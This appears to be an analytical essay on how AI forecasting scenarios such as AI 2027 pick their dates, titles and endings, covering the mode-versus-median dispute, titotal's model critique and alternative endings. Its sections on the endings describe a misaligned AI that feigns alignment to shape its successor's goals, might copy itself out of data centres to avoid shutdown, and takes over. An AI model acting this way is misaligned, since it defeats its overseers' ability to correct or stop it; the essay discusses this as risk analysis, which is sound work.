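The usual suggestion for avoiding these problems is to set a few coarse quantities first, such as the date of a milestone or the number of major shocks, and then choose details that fit them. One participant in the forum discussion compared this to physics. Physicists learn almost nothing from the single most likely arrangement of all the particles in a box, so they work with quantities that summarise the whole box. A forecaster could similarly estimate the most likely number of breakthroughs by some date without specifying which ones.

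In the five-step example, the author would start with the median total of 38 months and divide it unevenly, with one step stalling for more than a year. Equal steps of 7.6 months would add up to the right total but would again be too smooth, because in a typical run the shortest step takes about two and a half months and the longest about 15. The author would then add a shock or two. The result would look much more like real history than the 16-month story does.

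Aboulalaâ notes that choosing the most probable sequence only makes sense if a prediction gets full marks for being exactly right and none otherwise. No month-by-month story will ever be exactly right, so every such story would score zero under that rule. If a story instead gets partial credit for resembling what happens, the best choice is the one most similar, on average, to what might happen. This fits Kokotajlo's hope that the story would rhyme with reality, and it favours getting the date, the pace and the amount of chaos about right over making each month as likely as possible.

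Still, an author has to choose the details, and the choices are fairly arbitrary. If one of five similar steps will stall, each has a 20% chance of being the one. If one shock will happen in 33 months, each month has about a 3% chance. Lifland told Filan that including more crazy events gives critics more ammunition, since they can correctly call any one of them very unlikely. An author can reply that the event stands for a class of events, but only if the story makes clear which details represent a class and which are predictions.

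An author could also draw the details at random. Aboulalaâ points out that if a language model draws each word according to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one, the finished text is an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts. An author could do the same by rolling dice for each month's events. This would include shocks at the right rate, and nobody could accuse the author of steering the story. But a single draw may be strange, and an author who redraws until the story looks sensible is using judgment again, so random drawing works better for a set of stories than for one.

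Settling the outline first also leaves the question of which part of the outline to settle first, and this can change the story completely. Harms thinks things are more likely to go well if superintelligence arrives after 2030, and he recalls Kokotajlo saying the same. Suppose that a forecaster who shares this view has the following probabilities:

| | AI is misaligned | AI is aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
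| Superintelligence by the end of 2030 | 36% | 9% | 45% |
| Superintelligence later | 22% | 33% | 55% |
| Total | 58% | 42% | 100% |

A forecaster who picks the most likely coarse outcome, then the most likely detail that fits it, can reach different stories depending on whether the ending or the date comes first. If the forecaster starts with the ending, misalignment is more likely (58%), and misaligned AI more often comes early (36% against 22%), so the story is an early disaster. If the forecaster starts with the date, a late arrival is more likely (55%), and late AI is more often aligned (33% against 22%), so the story is a late success.

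With only four combinations, the forecaster can compare them all and see that the early disaster is the most likely, at 36%. But a scenario like AI 2027 also has to settle how far ahead the leading company is, whether China steals its model, how much the government intervenes and how fast takeoff goes. Six yes-or-no questions give 64 combinations, and few people could put a meaningful probability on each one. In practice, authors settle the questions in whatever order seems natural to them, and AI 2027 started with the date.

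## Why AI 2027 was set in 2027

When the team began drafting AI 2027 in January 2024, 2027 was lead author Kokotajlo's median for AGI. His median shifted to a later date before publication, but the team kept the story's date and had to describe it as something other than his median.

### The date during drafting

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, pieced together from old posts, surveys and forecasts. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. It reached 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there for about two years. He seems to have used it in his personal planning. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by about then.

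Lifland expected AGI much later:

| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |

Lifland wrote most of the first draft, so he spent early 2024 on a story in which AGI arrived 11 years before his own median. By publication the gap was three years, mostly because he had moved towards Kokotajlo. He thinks he changed his mind in mid-2024 at least partly because he spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He shortened his timelines again in December, because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI models did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Being around people with shorter timelines is much weaker evidence about AI than test scores are,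 so the near-agreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo in April 2025 counts for less than it would if they had reached it separately.

When AI 2027 was published, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The two versions of the published timelines model gave 2027 and 2028, but he chose a later date because the model might be wrong or incomplete and other forecasting methods seemed to give later dates. He then added a year to get from the superhuman coder to AGI. When FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, put its own estimates into the model, the median for a superhuman coder was 2032.

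Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 in February 2025, about two months before AI 2027 was published. He wrote that his main reason was an argument being developed by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast. They estimated when AI would reach very high scores on a benchmark, then added time for the gaps between scoring well and doing the real job. Kokotajlo said he probably found this convincing because of recent events, such as the slowdown in gains from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text.

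The story's timeline may have been earlier than Kokotajlo's median even before this. Lifland first told Filan that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI "or maybe superintelligence", then said his median for superintelligence might have been 2030. If 2030 is right, the story's first major milestones matched his 2027 median when drafting began, but its last, superintelligence in December 2027, came about three years before his median for it.

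The team considered moving the scenario back a year but decided against it. Kokotajlo later explained that a rewrite would have taken extra work and wouldn't really have changed the story's implications. That seems mostly right, since an arms race and a misaligned AI are about as worrying in 2028 as in 2027. But some of the plot would have had to change. For example, the committee's vote on whether to slow down would have fallen shortly before the November 2028 presidential election, which the team could hardly have ignored.

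According to a co-author, the story used Kokotajlo's date rather than an average of the team's because it was ultimately supposed to represent his view. The co-author thought giving one person the final say was better than design by committee. Looking back, the co-author said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between their views, but hadn't really considered it because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was leading the project.

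"Our best guess" is a slightly odd phrase for 2027, because one person chose the date, it was no longer his median, and his colleagues accepted it as plausible.

### Best guess, mode and 80th percentile

The AI Futures Project opens AI 2027 by predicting that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade, and calls the scenario "our best guess about what that might look like". Read literally, this is a guess about what superhuman AI would do, not when it would arrive. But most readers would reasonably assume that the guess included the date, because the title contains a year, every section has a date above it, and a few lines later the project gives its goal as "predictive accuracy".

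*AI 2027* addresses its date in the first footnote, which describes the story as "something like our mode", mentions some disagreement among the authors and refers readers to the timelines forecast for details. A commenter on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted the footnote to show that the team had disclosed this, but recalled that the site didn't give the median of Kokotajlo, whose view had set the date. The timelines forecast gave only the medians of Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote it.

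Alexander explained the choice of 2027 in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but that the team had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing the story would be annoying. Alexander and others on the team expected slower automation and had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so he suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, or roughly the 20th percentile by date.

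A single forecaster can hold all of these views at once. Two invented forecasters illustrate this, each with a lognormal distribution, at the time of publication, over the time until AGI. One has a median in mid-2028, like Kokotajlo's, and a peak in mid-2027. The other has a median in mid-2031, like Lifland's, and enough uncertainty to give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

| | Median in mid-2028 | Median in mid-2031 |
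|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI in 2026 | 15% | 8.1% |
| Chance of AGI in 2027 | 24% | 10.4% |
| Chance of AGI in 2028 | 20% | 10.0% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | 39% | 20% |

Both forecasters have 2027 as their modal year. For the one whose median is 2031, AGI at the end of 2027 is also exactly at the 80th percentile for speed. Alexander's description and footnote 1 are therefore consistent, even though "most likely year" sounds much more confident than "faster than 80% of the possibilities".

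The story's date came from Kokotajlo, but for him, with a 2028 median, AGI at the end of 2027 is only about a 61st percentile fast outcome. The percentile that Alexander gave at launch seems to describe the rest of the team better, and to have come from them. One co-author, whose median had never been as early as 2027, later said that AI 2027 had been roughly their own 80th percentile for speed.

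The table also shows how easily the modal year can change. The forecaster with the later median gives 2027 less than half a percentage point more probability than 2028, so a trivial change of opinion would make 2028 the mode. The median is much less fragile, because a small change of opinion moves it only slightly. Looking back, Lifland put the team's modes at around 2027 to 2028, and he told Filan that the team saw 2027 as "one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year". This is a bit weaker than calling it the modal year, and probably more accurate.

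Different people have also applied the word to different milestones. Lifland used it for the superhuman coder, Alexander was writing about the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself), and footnote 1 refers to AGI. All of these happen in 2027 in the story, but a forecaster who expects a gap of a year or more between the milestones could easily have a different modal year for each.

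### Whether choosing the mode is disingenuous

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argued that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, so people should plan for a wide range of dates. In the comments, a reader found it strange that the person behind AI 2027 had a median of around 2031, and asked why the story wasn't called AI 2031. Ord pointed to the AI Futures Project's account of how its views had changed.

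This explained the newer forecast of 2031, but not the choice of 2027. The reader replied that even in 2025 Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2031, so surely the team should have chosen 2029 or 2030. The reader still found it a bit disingenuous to pick the most likely year.

A co-author of AI 2027 said that using the mode seemed fine as long as it fell "between roughly 15th and 85th percentiles" and the authors were transparent about it. In recounting the history of the date, the co-author added that the other authors had been happy to help because they considered 2027 plausible enough and close enough to a modal scenario.

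The percentile condition is quite loose. For the invented forecaster with a median in 2031, the 15th percentile is in mid-2027 and the 85th is in 2042, so a story set in almost any year from 2027 to 2042 would meet the condition. AI 2027 would only just meet it, since in Alexander's summary AI passes through the human level in mid-2027.

Some modal dates would fail this condition. In a lognormal distribution, the mode's percentile is Φ(−σ), where σ is the spread and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The mode is at the 31st percentile when σ is 0.5, at the 16th when σ is 1, and below the 15th once σ passes about 1.04. At that point the 90th percentile of the waiting time is about 14 times the 10th, for example 28 years against 2. So a very uncertain forecaster can't justify a modal date under this condition, which seems sensible, because their mode would be early and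 not very likely.

The condition rules out only extreme dates, so the answer to the charge of disingenuousness depends mostly on transparency. The team published the footnote and Alexander's post. Kokotajlo also posted about the change of median on a forum and on Twitter, and he told Kevin Roose about the difference between his median and his mode in an interview for the *New York Times*. He later wrote that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it. None of this looks like an attempt to hide anything. A reader can still fairly complain that the most prominent phrase was "best guess" and that the qualification was in a footnote.

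Another commenter defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. Someone might expect a project to take six months but, when asked to write out the steps, produce a plan that takes four. The other two months are a buffer for delays, only some of which the person expects. The six-month figure is more useful for planning, but a colleague who wants to follow or criticise the reasoning may find the four-month version easier to use. On this view, AI 2027 is the step-by-step version, and the authors' medians of 2028 and 2031 include the delays.

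One reader of AI 2027 wasn't persuaded by the choice of year, and thought "roughly as expected" should mean a date between 2028 and 2031, since 2027 would require every improvement to arrive without a roadblock. Both positions are right, but for different audiences. A scenario without delays could work well for a researcher who wants to check the causal steps. But the AI Futures Project also hoped to warn the public and policymakers, who are more like people making plans and need a date that allows for delays.

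The analogy also doesn't quite match how the team chose 2027. The team used Kokotajlo's median, which presumably included the delays, rather than removing them from a later estimate. His median changed afterward.

The two commenters also disagreed about whether it would be worse to give a date that was too early or too late. The reader worried that once 2027 had passed, many people would decide that "those tech-bro idiots" were always wrong and miss the point of the story, and so thought leading figures in AI should lean towards later dates. The other commenter replied that someone could equally think it prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

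This is a good argument for publishing a fast scenario. A city would want to know about a flood with a 20% chance of arriving this year. But it would also want to know that the chance was 20%, and the argument doesn't support calling such a scenario a best guess. The co-author gave some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but was not sure that this had affected the choice of year. The co-author also said that how well a date would spread was not an explicit consideration.

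### titotal's critique of the modelling

titotal (2025) objected more harshly in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, had been happy to dismiss AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to go through the code after the story kept spreading. One of titotal's complaints was that its authors presented the story as a forecast based on rigorous modelling, even though none of them believed 2027 was the median year. AI 2027 came with five research supplements, simulation code and sophisticated-looking graphs. titotal suspected that people took it so seriously because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research.

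The statement about medians was correct by the time of publication. The footnote refers readers to the modelling for details, but the drafting history shows that the team had set the story in 2027 before the model was finished.

Most of the faults titotal found concern details of the model, but one is directly relevant to the idea of a modal year. One method in the timelines forecast extends a trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The forecast starts with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which first doubles after 4.5 months. In one version, each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6.

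These times shrink quickly enough to have a finite total, even if there are infinitely many of them:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

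An AI that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless, so starting the model there should change the forecast completely. The median did change a lot, because the model gave the accelerating trend only about a 40% to 45% chance, and the starting point matters much more under the other trends. But the early peak, which is the mode, comes from the accelerating trend and hardly depends on how capable AI is today. This is awkward for the team, which defended its date as the mode, because the mode was the part of the model's output that depended least on evidence about current AI.

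One of the forecast's authors answered a similar objection in a forum discussion, saying that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different results and that all the versions could reasonably have a mode around 2027 or 2028. Companies probably couldn't keep increasing their spending and research staff at the same rate for much longer, so the author expected progress to slow in about 2029. If so, a superhuman coder is more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in any given year after it. This is a reason to expect an early mode, but it doesn't show that the mode has a high probability.

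Lifland replied to the whole critique under his username, elifland, on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded three mistakes:

- A graph the team had shared on Twitter did not closely match a typical run of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the date in the story.
- One argument for accelerating progress, based on companies releasing their models sooner after training them, didn't work, and the team would remove it.
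- The forecast of when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench was inconsistent with the forecast of time horizons.

The team paid titotal $500 under its bounty programme. Lifland agreed that parts of the write-up were unclear, which he attributed to a lack of polish rather than malice.

Lifland didn't accept that the criticisms overturned the main conclusion, which he described as a serious possibility of superhuman coders by 2027. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance by the end of 2027. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that progress had no built-in acceleration would still get a chance of more than 10%. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median, then edited his reply to say that it plausibly would. By July his median for AGI had moved from 2031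 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

In December 2025 he and his colleagues published a longer answer, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the mistakes together made the model bad.

Lifland's defence works for the claim he made, because if there was a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, a story about that possibility was well worth writing. But "a serious possibility" is a weaker description than "best guess" or even "mode", and it is closest to Alexander's suggestion of a fast scenario. The defence also doesn't address the complaint that the supplements made the story's date look better supported than it was.

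In the discussion that followed, one author partly accepted that complaint. The author thought the front page had been fairly careful, since it called the story a best guess and never claimed that straightforward extrapolation supported it. But the timelines forecast did not prominently state that it relied on many non-obvious parameter choices, and the author agreed that people could get the wrong impression. The author was reluctant to add a disclaimer, fearing that some readers would conclude the forecast was useless, and admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

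Another critic feared that AI safety would look like a failed doomsday prophecy in 2028. A co-author replied that the team "probably should have done better" at making its uncertainty clear in the first release, or should have taken the time to move the story later once Kokotajlo's median changed. The co-author hoped to set future stories further out and to communicate the team's distributions better.

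### A single year in the title

Some people objected to the title regardless of the authors' forecasts. A researcher whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project later said the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gain, on "the altar of pretending to be a prophet". Kokotajlo replied that the team hadn't chosen a title at the time of the interview, and that an objection before launch would probably have led them to change it.

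He could check how the team had chosen the title because it had held a survey. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 story, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". By then, discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and contain "27". With hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than the title they used, and he had made it an unofficial subtitle when posting the story on a forum. Another participant pointed out that even this option had come with the web address superintelligence2027.com.

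Several people in the discussion defended the title. One thought the alternatives would have attracted less attention and that the title summarised the scenario clearly. Another pointed out that the story has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence is like and is mostly about the trends leading up to it, so "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have described it inaccurately. A third argued that people who believe AGI may be that close should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and correct them if it doesn't happen.

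This last argument would justify a year in the title only if the year were a prediction that could fail. The authors say they were never confident in 2027, so they would not be refuted if the year passed without AGI. The invented forecaster with the 2031 median gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive in a year other than 2027. A critic who declares the forecast wrong on January 1, 2028 will have misunderstood it, but the title encourages people to judge it that way.

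One participant doubted that the year in the title would matter much, reasoning that if AI is clearly extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and if it isn't, calling the story AI 2029 wouldn't have helped. The participant underrated the value of two more years, particularly if progress is fast but AGI is late. Still, any single year, including the median, would have had the same basic problem. The title AI 2031, for example, would have obscured the chance of AGI by 2027, which the team most wanted people to notice.

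In another forum exchange, a commenter suggested that forecasters publish made-up numbers with about a dozen caveats, and that readers ignore every caveat and accuse them of claiming to be rigorous. The commenter called AI 2027 a great example. Someone else replied that what readers ignore depends on how authors present their results, and that a title like "AI 2027-2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore.

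Even a twenty-year range would have been narrow compared with the project's more recent forecasts of superintelligence, whose 10th and 90th percentiles are 2027 and 2195 for Kokotajlo, and 2028 and 2165 for Lifland. A title that covered most of the probability would have been nearly useless. A sentence or two at the top of the story could express a wide distribution better than a title. Ord's readers suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and Ord proposed telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

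A footnote can't do the same job, because people repeat a title without the page it came from, and only readers who open the page and look for the footnote see the correction. Even careful readers can be mistaken. Mowshowitz follows these forecasts closely, and the AI Futures Project thanks him as a reviewer of the text, but in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* he wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events "since publication". Kokotajlo had moved it before publication. The footnote couldn't have corrected this mistake, because it mentioned a later median but didn't specify whose it was or how much later.

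The footnote was badly placed and contained no numbers. It showed that the authors were not certain about 2027, but not how likely they thought it was. A line under the title could have fixed both problems: "Our lead author's median for AGI is 2028, and others on the team have medians as late as the early 2030s."

However, more caveats might not have been enough. The critic who worried about 2028 thought that AI 2027 already had enough disclaimers, but that its citations, statistics and precise dates contradicted them by making it look like serious academic work with confident conclusions. This slightly overstates the problem, since some readers clearly noticed the disclaimers and used them to challenge the authors. But it does suggest that a caveat works best when it is as prominent and specific as the claim it qualifies.

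On November 22, 2025, the authors moved the qualification into the main text by adding a paragraph to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". It says that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. Two months later, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. The new paragraph is much easier to notice than footnote 1, but it doesn't say in the text how likely the authors had thought 2027 was, and readers can't infer this from the word "modal", since a most likely year could have had a 24% chance or a 10% one.

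## Scenarios with more than one ending

A second ending, like a caveat, can warn readers that a story may not come true. An author who publishes two endings to one story claims only that both are possible, though printing them side by side can make them seem equally likely. An ending that the author left out may be more likely than either.

### Two endings from one vote

AI 2027 splits in October 2027, when the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a model the company's staff suspect is misaligned. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, with no particular result in mind. It then returned to the vote and wrote the slowdown ending, which was harder because it had to reach a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

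The slowdown ending is therefore a best guess only if we assume that humans stay in control. Similarly, someone can describe how a football team would most likely win from 3–0 down without expecting the team to win.

When Filan said he understood the authors to consider the race ending more likely, Lifland didn't dispute it. But neither ending has a stated probability, so readers can't tell whether the authors would put the odds at 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

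Lifland said the team included a second ending partly to show what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. The team also didn't want to seem overconfident, and it hoped to appeal to a wider range of readers by showing that it took both outcomes seriously. The AI Futures Project adds on its website that it hoped to draw criticism from more optimistic people. It thinks many of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and it would like them to write their own scenario of about ten pages.

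The second ending corrects overconfidence only about whether things turn out well. Both endings have the same Chinese theft and the same misaligned AI, and superintelligence arrives about four months apart, in December 2027 if OpenBrain races and in April 2028 if it slows down. The authors' own medians for AGI were later and more spread out, so a reader who took the two endings as the full range of what they expected would badly underestimate their uncertainty.

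### The endings that AI 2027 leaves out

The endings differ in the committee's vote and in whether the attempt to fix the AI works, which it does in the slowdown ending. Researchers cut the link between copies of Agent-4 and question them separately, and the copies contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model that has to reason in plain English, so people can check what it is thinking. That model speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Three versions later the company has a superintelligence, and AIs have written most of the evidence that it is safe. The researchers have no way to be sure, but it turns out to be aligned.

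So there are two separate questions, whether the committee slows down and whether humans keep control, and they give four combinations. AI 2027 shows two of them. Here is an invented set of probabilities for someone who assumes that events have reached the vote:

| Committee's decision | Outcome | Chance | In AI 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | AI takes over | 54% | Yes |
| Race | Humans keep control | 6% | No |
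| Slow down | AI takes over | 30% | No |
| Slow down | Humans keep control | 10% | Yes |

In this example, slowing down raises the chance that humans keep control from 10% (6 out of 60) to 25% (10 out of 40). It is clearly the better choice, but humans still lose control three times out of four. The authors can therefore prefer the slowdown vote, as they say they do, and also think that the slowdown ending is lucky, without contradicting themselves. But a reader who sees only the two published endings could easily conclude that voting to slow down is enough to keep humans in control.

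In the hopeful ending, the committee has the power to control the superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee gives up that power or keeps it. The project calls both futures plausible and lists reasons for each, but doesn't say which it finds likelier.

### How much luck the slowdown ending needs

Harms thinks that the race ending is the only realistic one. He wrote that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and that people should understand it as an exercise in hope. He had several specific doubts:

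- Agent-4 would probably have read AI 2027 itself. It would foresee that the committee might shut it down, and would copy itself out of the company's data centres as a precaution.
- Political leaders would respond to signs of misalignment by asking for better oversight, not for a fundamentally different kind of AI. Harms held this view less firmly than the others.
- If one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to a third country.
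- The 2028 American election would be far more divisive than in the story, which could break up the cooperation that the ending relies on.
- Choosing models because they seem safe could favour models that are good at seeming safe.

The first doubt is the most damaging because it affects the fork as well as the ending. If copies of Agent-4 are already running elsewhere by October, the committee's vote comes too late to matter much. The AI Futures Project answers within the story that Agent-4 has no need to escape. As long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain will trust it to design the next model, and it can give that model whatever goals it likes. This is a reasonable plan for an AI that expects to remain trusted, but Harms argues that a very capable AI would also prepare for losing that trust.

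Filan asked Lifland whether the good ending depended on humanity being luckier than it should be in several places, as well as on people choosing to slow down. Lifland said it did. He thought all the authors would at least agree that the people in the ending couldn't be very confident of success, because the race with China left them too little time. The authors' exact probabilities differed, and he said he would have liked a more robust story.

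He and Harms therefore disagree mainly about how improbable the ending is and how to label it. Harms doesn't object to hopeful stories, and he had written one for his own research proposal, but he wants authors to flag them. Just before the split, the AI Futures Project tells readers that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Its frankest warning comes after the story is over, where it says that the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describes a way of muddling through that involves luck. But in the heading of that note, the project calls the scenario "a forecast, not a recommendation", and Harms complains that the slowdown ending isn't much of a forecast either. The project warns readers much more clearly against copying the ending than against expecting it.

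The race ending also contains many unlikely details, such as the AI killing almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. But Lifland told Filan that the team considered the outcome overdetermined once misaligned AIs were running everything, meaning that if one method failed, another would work. The details of the race ending can therefore be wrong without changing how it ends, whereas the slowdown ending turns out well only if several of its lucky breaks happen. This difference depends on the AI being misaligned and hard to fix, which someone more optimistic would dispute.

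### The long slowdown that the team couldn't write

Lifland said the team tried for a while to write an ending that needed less luck, one that would still turn out well if a pause of two or three months wasn't long enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

One of the authors outlined the abandoned version in a forum discussion. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after finding strong evidence of misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty pausing work on AI smarter than humans and enforce it through controls on computing power. Researchers then take as long as they need to solve alignment, perhaps one year or perhaps twenty or more. Finally, a large share of humanity gets some say in what the resulting AI should do.

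Lifland thought the failure was informative because it showed how much would have to go right politically if alignment took years. It may also reflect a difficulty with stories, since big policy reversals always sound unrealistic in advance, as another participant in the discussion pointed out. Anyone who predicted that European powers would accept the independence of their colonies, or that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave, would have seemed ridiculous.

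The team's failure to write a convincing long slowdown is some evidence that one is unlikely, but weaker evidence than it might seem. Writing one period at a time probably made a slowdown harder to write convincingly, because a policy reversal will rarely look like the most likely next event, even if it is fairly likely to happen at some point.

The team later returned to the idea in AI 2040, which recommends a verified international slowdown, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Introducing Plan A* says that AI 2040 assumes America makes only good choices.

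### Why the team's games start in April 2027

The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the story, six months before the vote, because that is the last period that feels to it "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It gives three reasons for expecting events to reach the point where China steals a superhuman coder: governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before anyone has automated research engineering, no AI company is likely to become secure enough to stop China in the near future, and the race towards AGI seems to be tightening.

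All three are predictions that existing conditions will continue, which are usually safer than predictions of what someone will do in a crisis. After April, the story depends increasingly on decisions made by a few people, and then by AIs. The authors were so uncertain about dates that "robust" here has to refer to the situation rather than the month.

Harms questioned whether even the situation before the vote is robust. He doubted that China would use up valuable spies to steal a model by February 2027, because he thought it was fairly content to follow slightly behind. He also expected several American companies to stay close together, whereas AI 2027 has one company three to nine months ahead of the rest. The vote is about whether that company should slow down, which would achieve much less if others could catch up within weeks.

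Both endings fall entirely within the part of the story that the authors trust least. The AI Futures Project says it explored many other branches while writing, isn't particularly attached to the one it published, and would like critics to branch off wherever they think the story first goes wrong. David Abecassis, who gave the team early ideas and feedback, wrote one such branch. The two endings split in October 2027 over whether to race or slow down, so that choice is irrelevant to a critic who thinks the story goes wrong in 2026.

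The games could give a rough estimate of how likely each branch is, since each game is in effect another continuation from April. Harms encouraged Kokotajlo to go through his notes and compile statistics on how the games had ended. But someone in each game has to decide whether the AI is misaligned, so the statistics would partly reflect what the players already believed.

### Ten endings without odds

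The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses branches differently in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. It finalized the content in April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. CFG sorts the scenarios by whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI.

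In Plateau, for example, progress has slowed by 2027, and the leading company bets on a training run five times larger than that of any public model. In one ending the run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes a cheap and useful everyday tool. In the other the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download, and hackers remove its safeguards and cause a worldwide wave of cyberattacks. Which ending happens depends on how well the larger run works, which nobody in the story can choose, whereas in AI 2027 it depends on a decision. Policymakers can use the first kind of fork to work out what to prepare for, and the second for ideas about what they should do.

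The two axes are mainly a guide for readers. According to its methodology page, CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG removed the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised those with help from 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

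CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that could lead there rather than focus on which was more probable. It describes the scenarios as "not predictive". It also left out one combination, in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The share of the ten endings that are disasters is therefore not CFG's estimate of the chance of disaster.

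Judgments of likelihood are hard to avoid altogether, however. CFG had to make some to discard implausible combinations, and not all of those judgments are obvious. It ruled out as unrealistic an American–Chinese AI arms race without automated AI research, although both governments could easily start spending heavily because they expected such automation. CFG also lists among its main conclusions that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which is a probability claim about the whole set of futures, though without a number.

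CFG leaves out the odds, which suits its aim of testing policies against a range of futures. A policy that helps in all ten endings is worth adopting whatever their probabilities. But many policies are expensive and help in only a few. Suppose a government could spend €10 billion on defences that would prevent €100 billion of damage if the wave of cyberattacks came and would otherwise be useless. The spending is worthwhile on average only if the chance of the attacks is above 10%, so the government would have to estimate that chance itself.

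## Stories offered as illustrations or recommendations

A story can be wrong even if its authors attach no odds to it. In one scenario in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, companies find that serious use of AI requires customisation, security reviews and staff training, so the benefits arrive slowly. Investors, who are also nervous about geopolitics and the economy, lose their enthusiasm, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up. CFG offers this only as something that could happen, but it is still a bad illustration if slow adoption wouldn't put investors off, or if a funding shortage wouldn't slow AI down as much as it does in the story.

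An illustrative narrative makes a claim about what is possible, and usually about how one event could lead to the next. Waiting to see what happens does little to test either claim. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* is one of the three stories that met the AI Futures Project's standard for an alternative scenario, along with Rudolf Laine's and Samuel Hammond's. If two years pass without a takeover, the "might" in Clymer's title could still have been correct. To contradict it, someone would have to argue that AI couldn't have taken over that quickly, for instance because a necessary step takes longer.

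Authors can also be very confident about an outcome while claiming little about how it will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, includes a story of an AI taking over. Someone could reject every step of that story and still accept the title, which also covers every other way events could unfold. To challenge the main claim, a critic would have to argue that people could survive the arrival of superintelligence. The story can help readers who can't picture any way superintelligence could kill everyone, but it doesn't show that this would happen in every case.

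### What AI 2040 recommends and what it predicts

Recommendation scenarios are more complicated because their authors also have to predict what would happen if people took their advice. The main example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. It came out on July 9, 2026 and is 90 pages long, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide for business executives. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, as Kokotajlo did for *AI 2027*.

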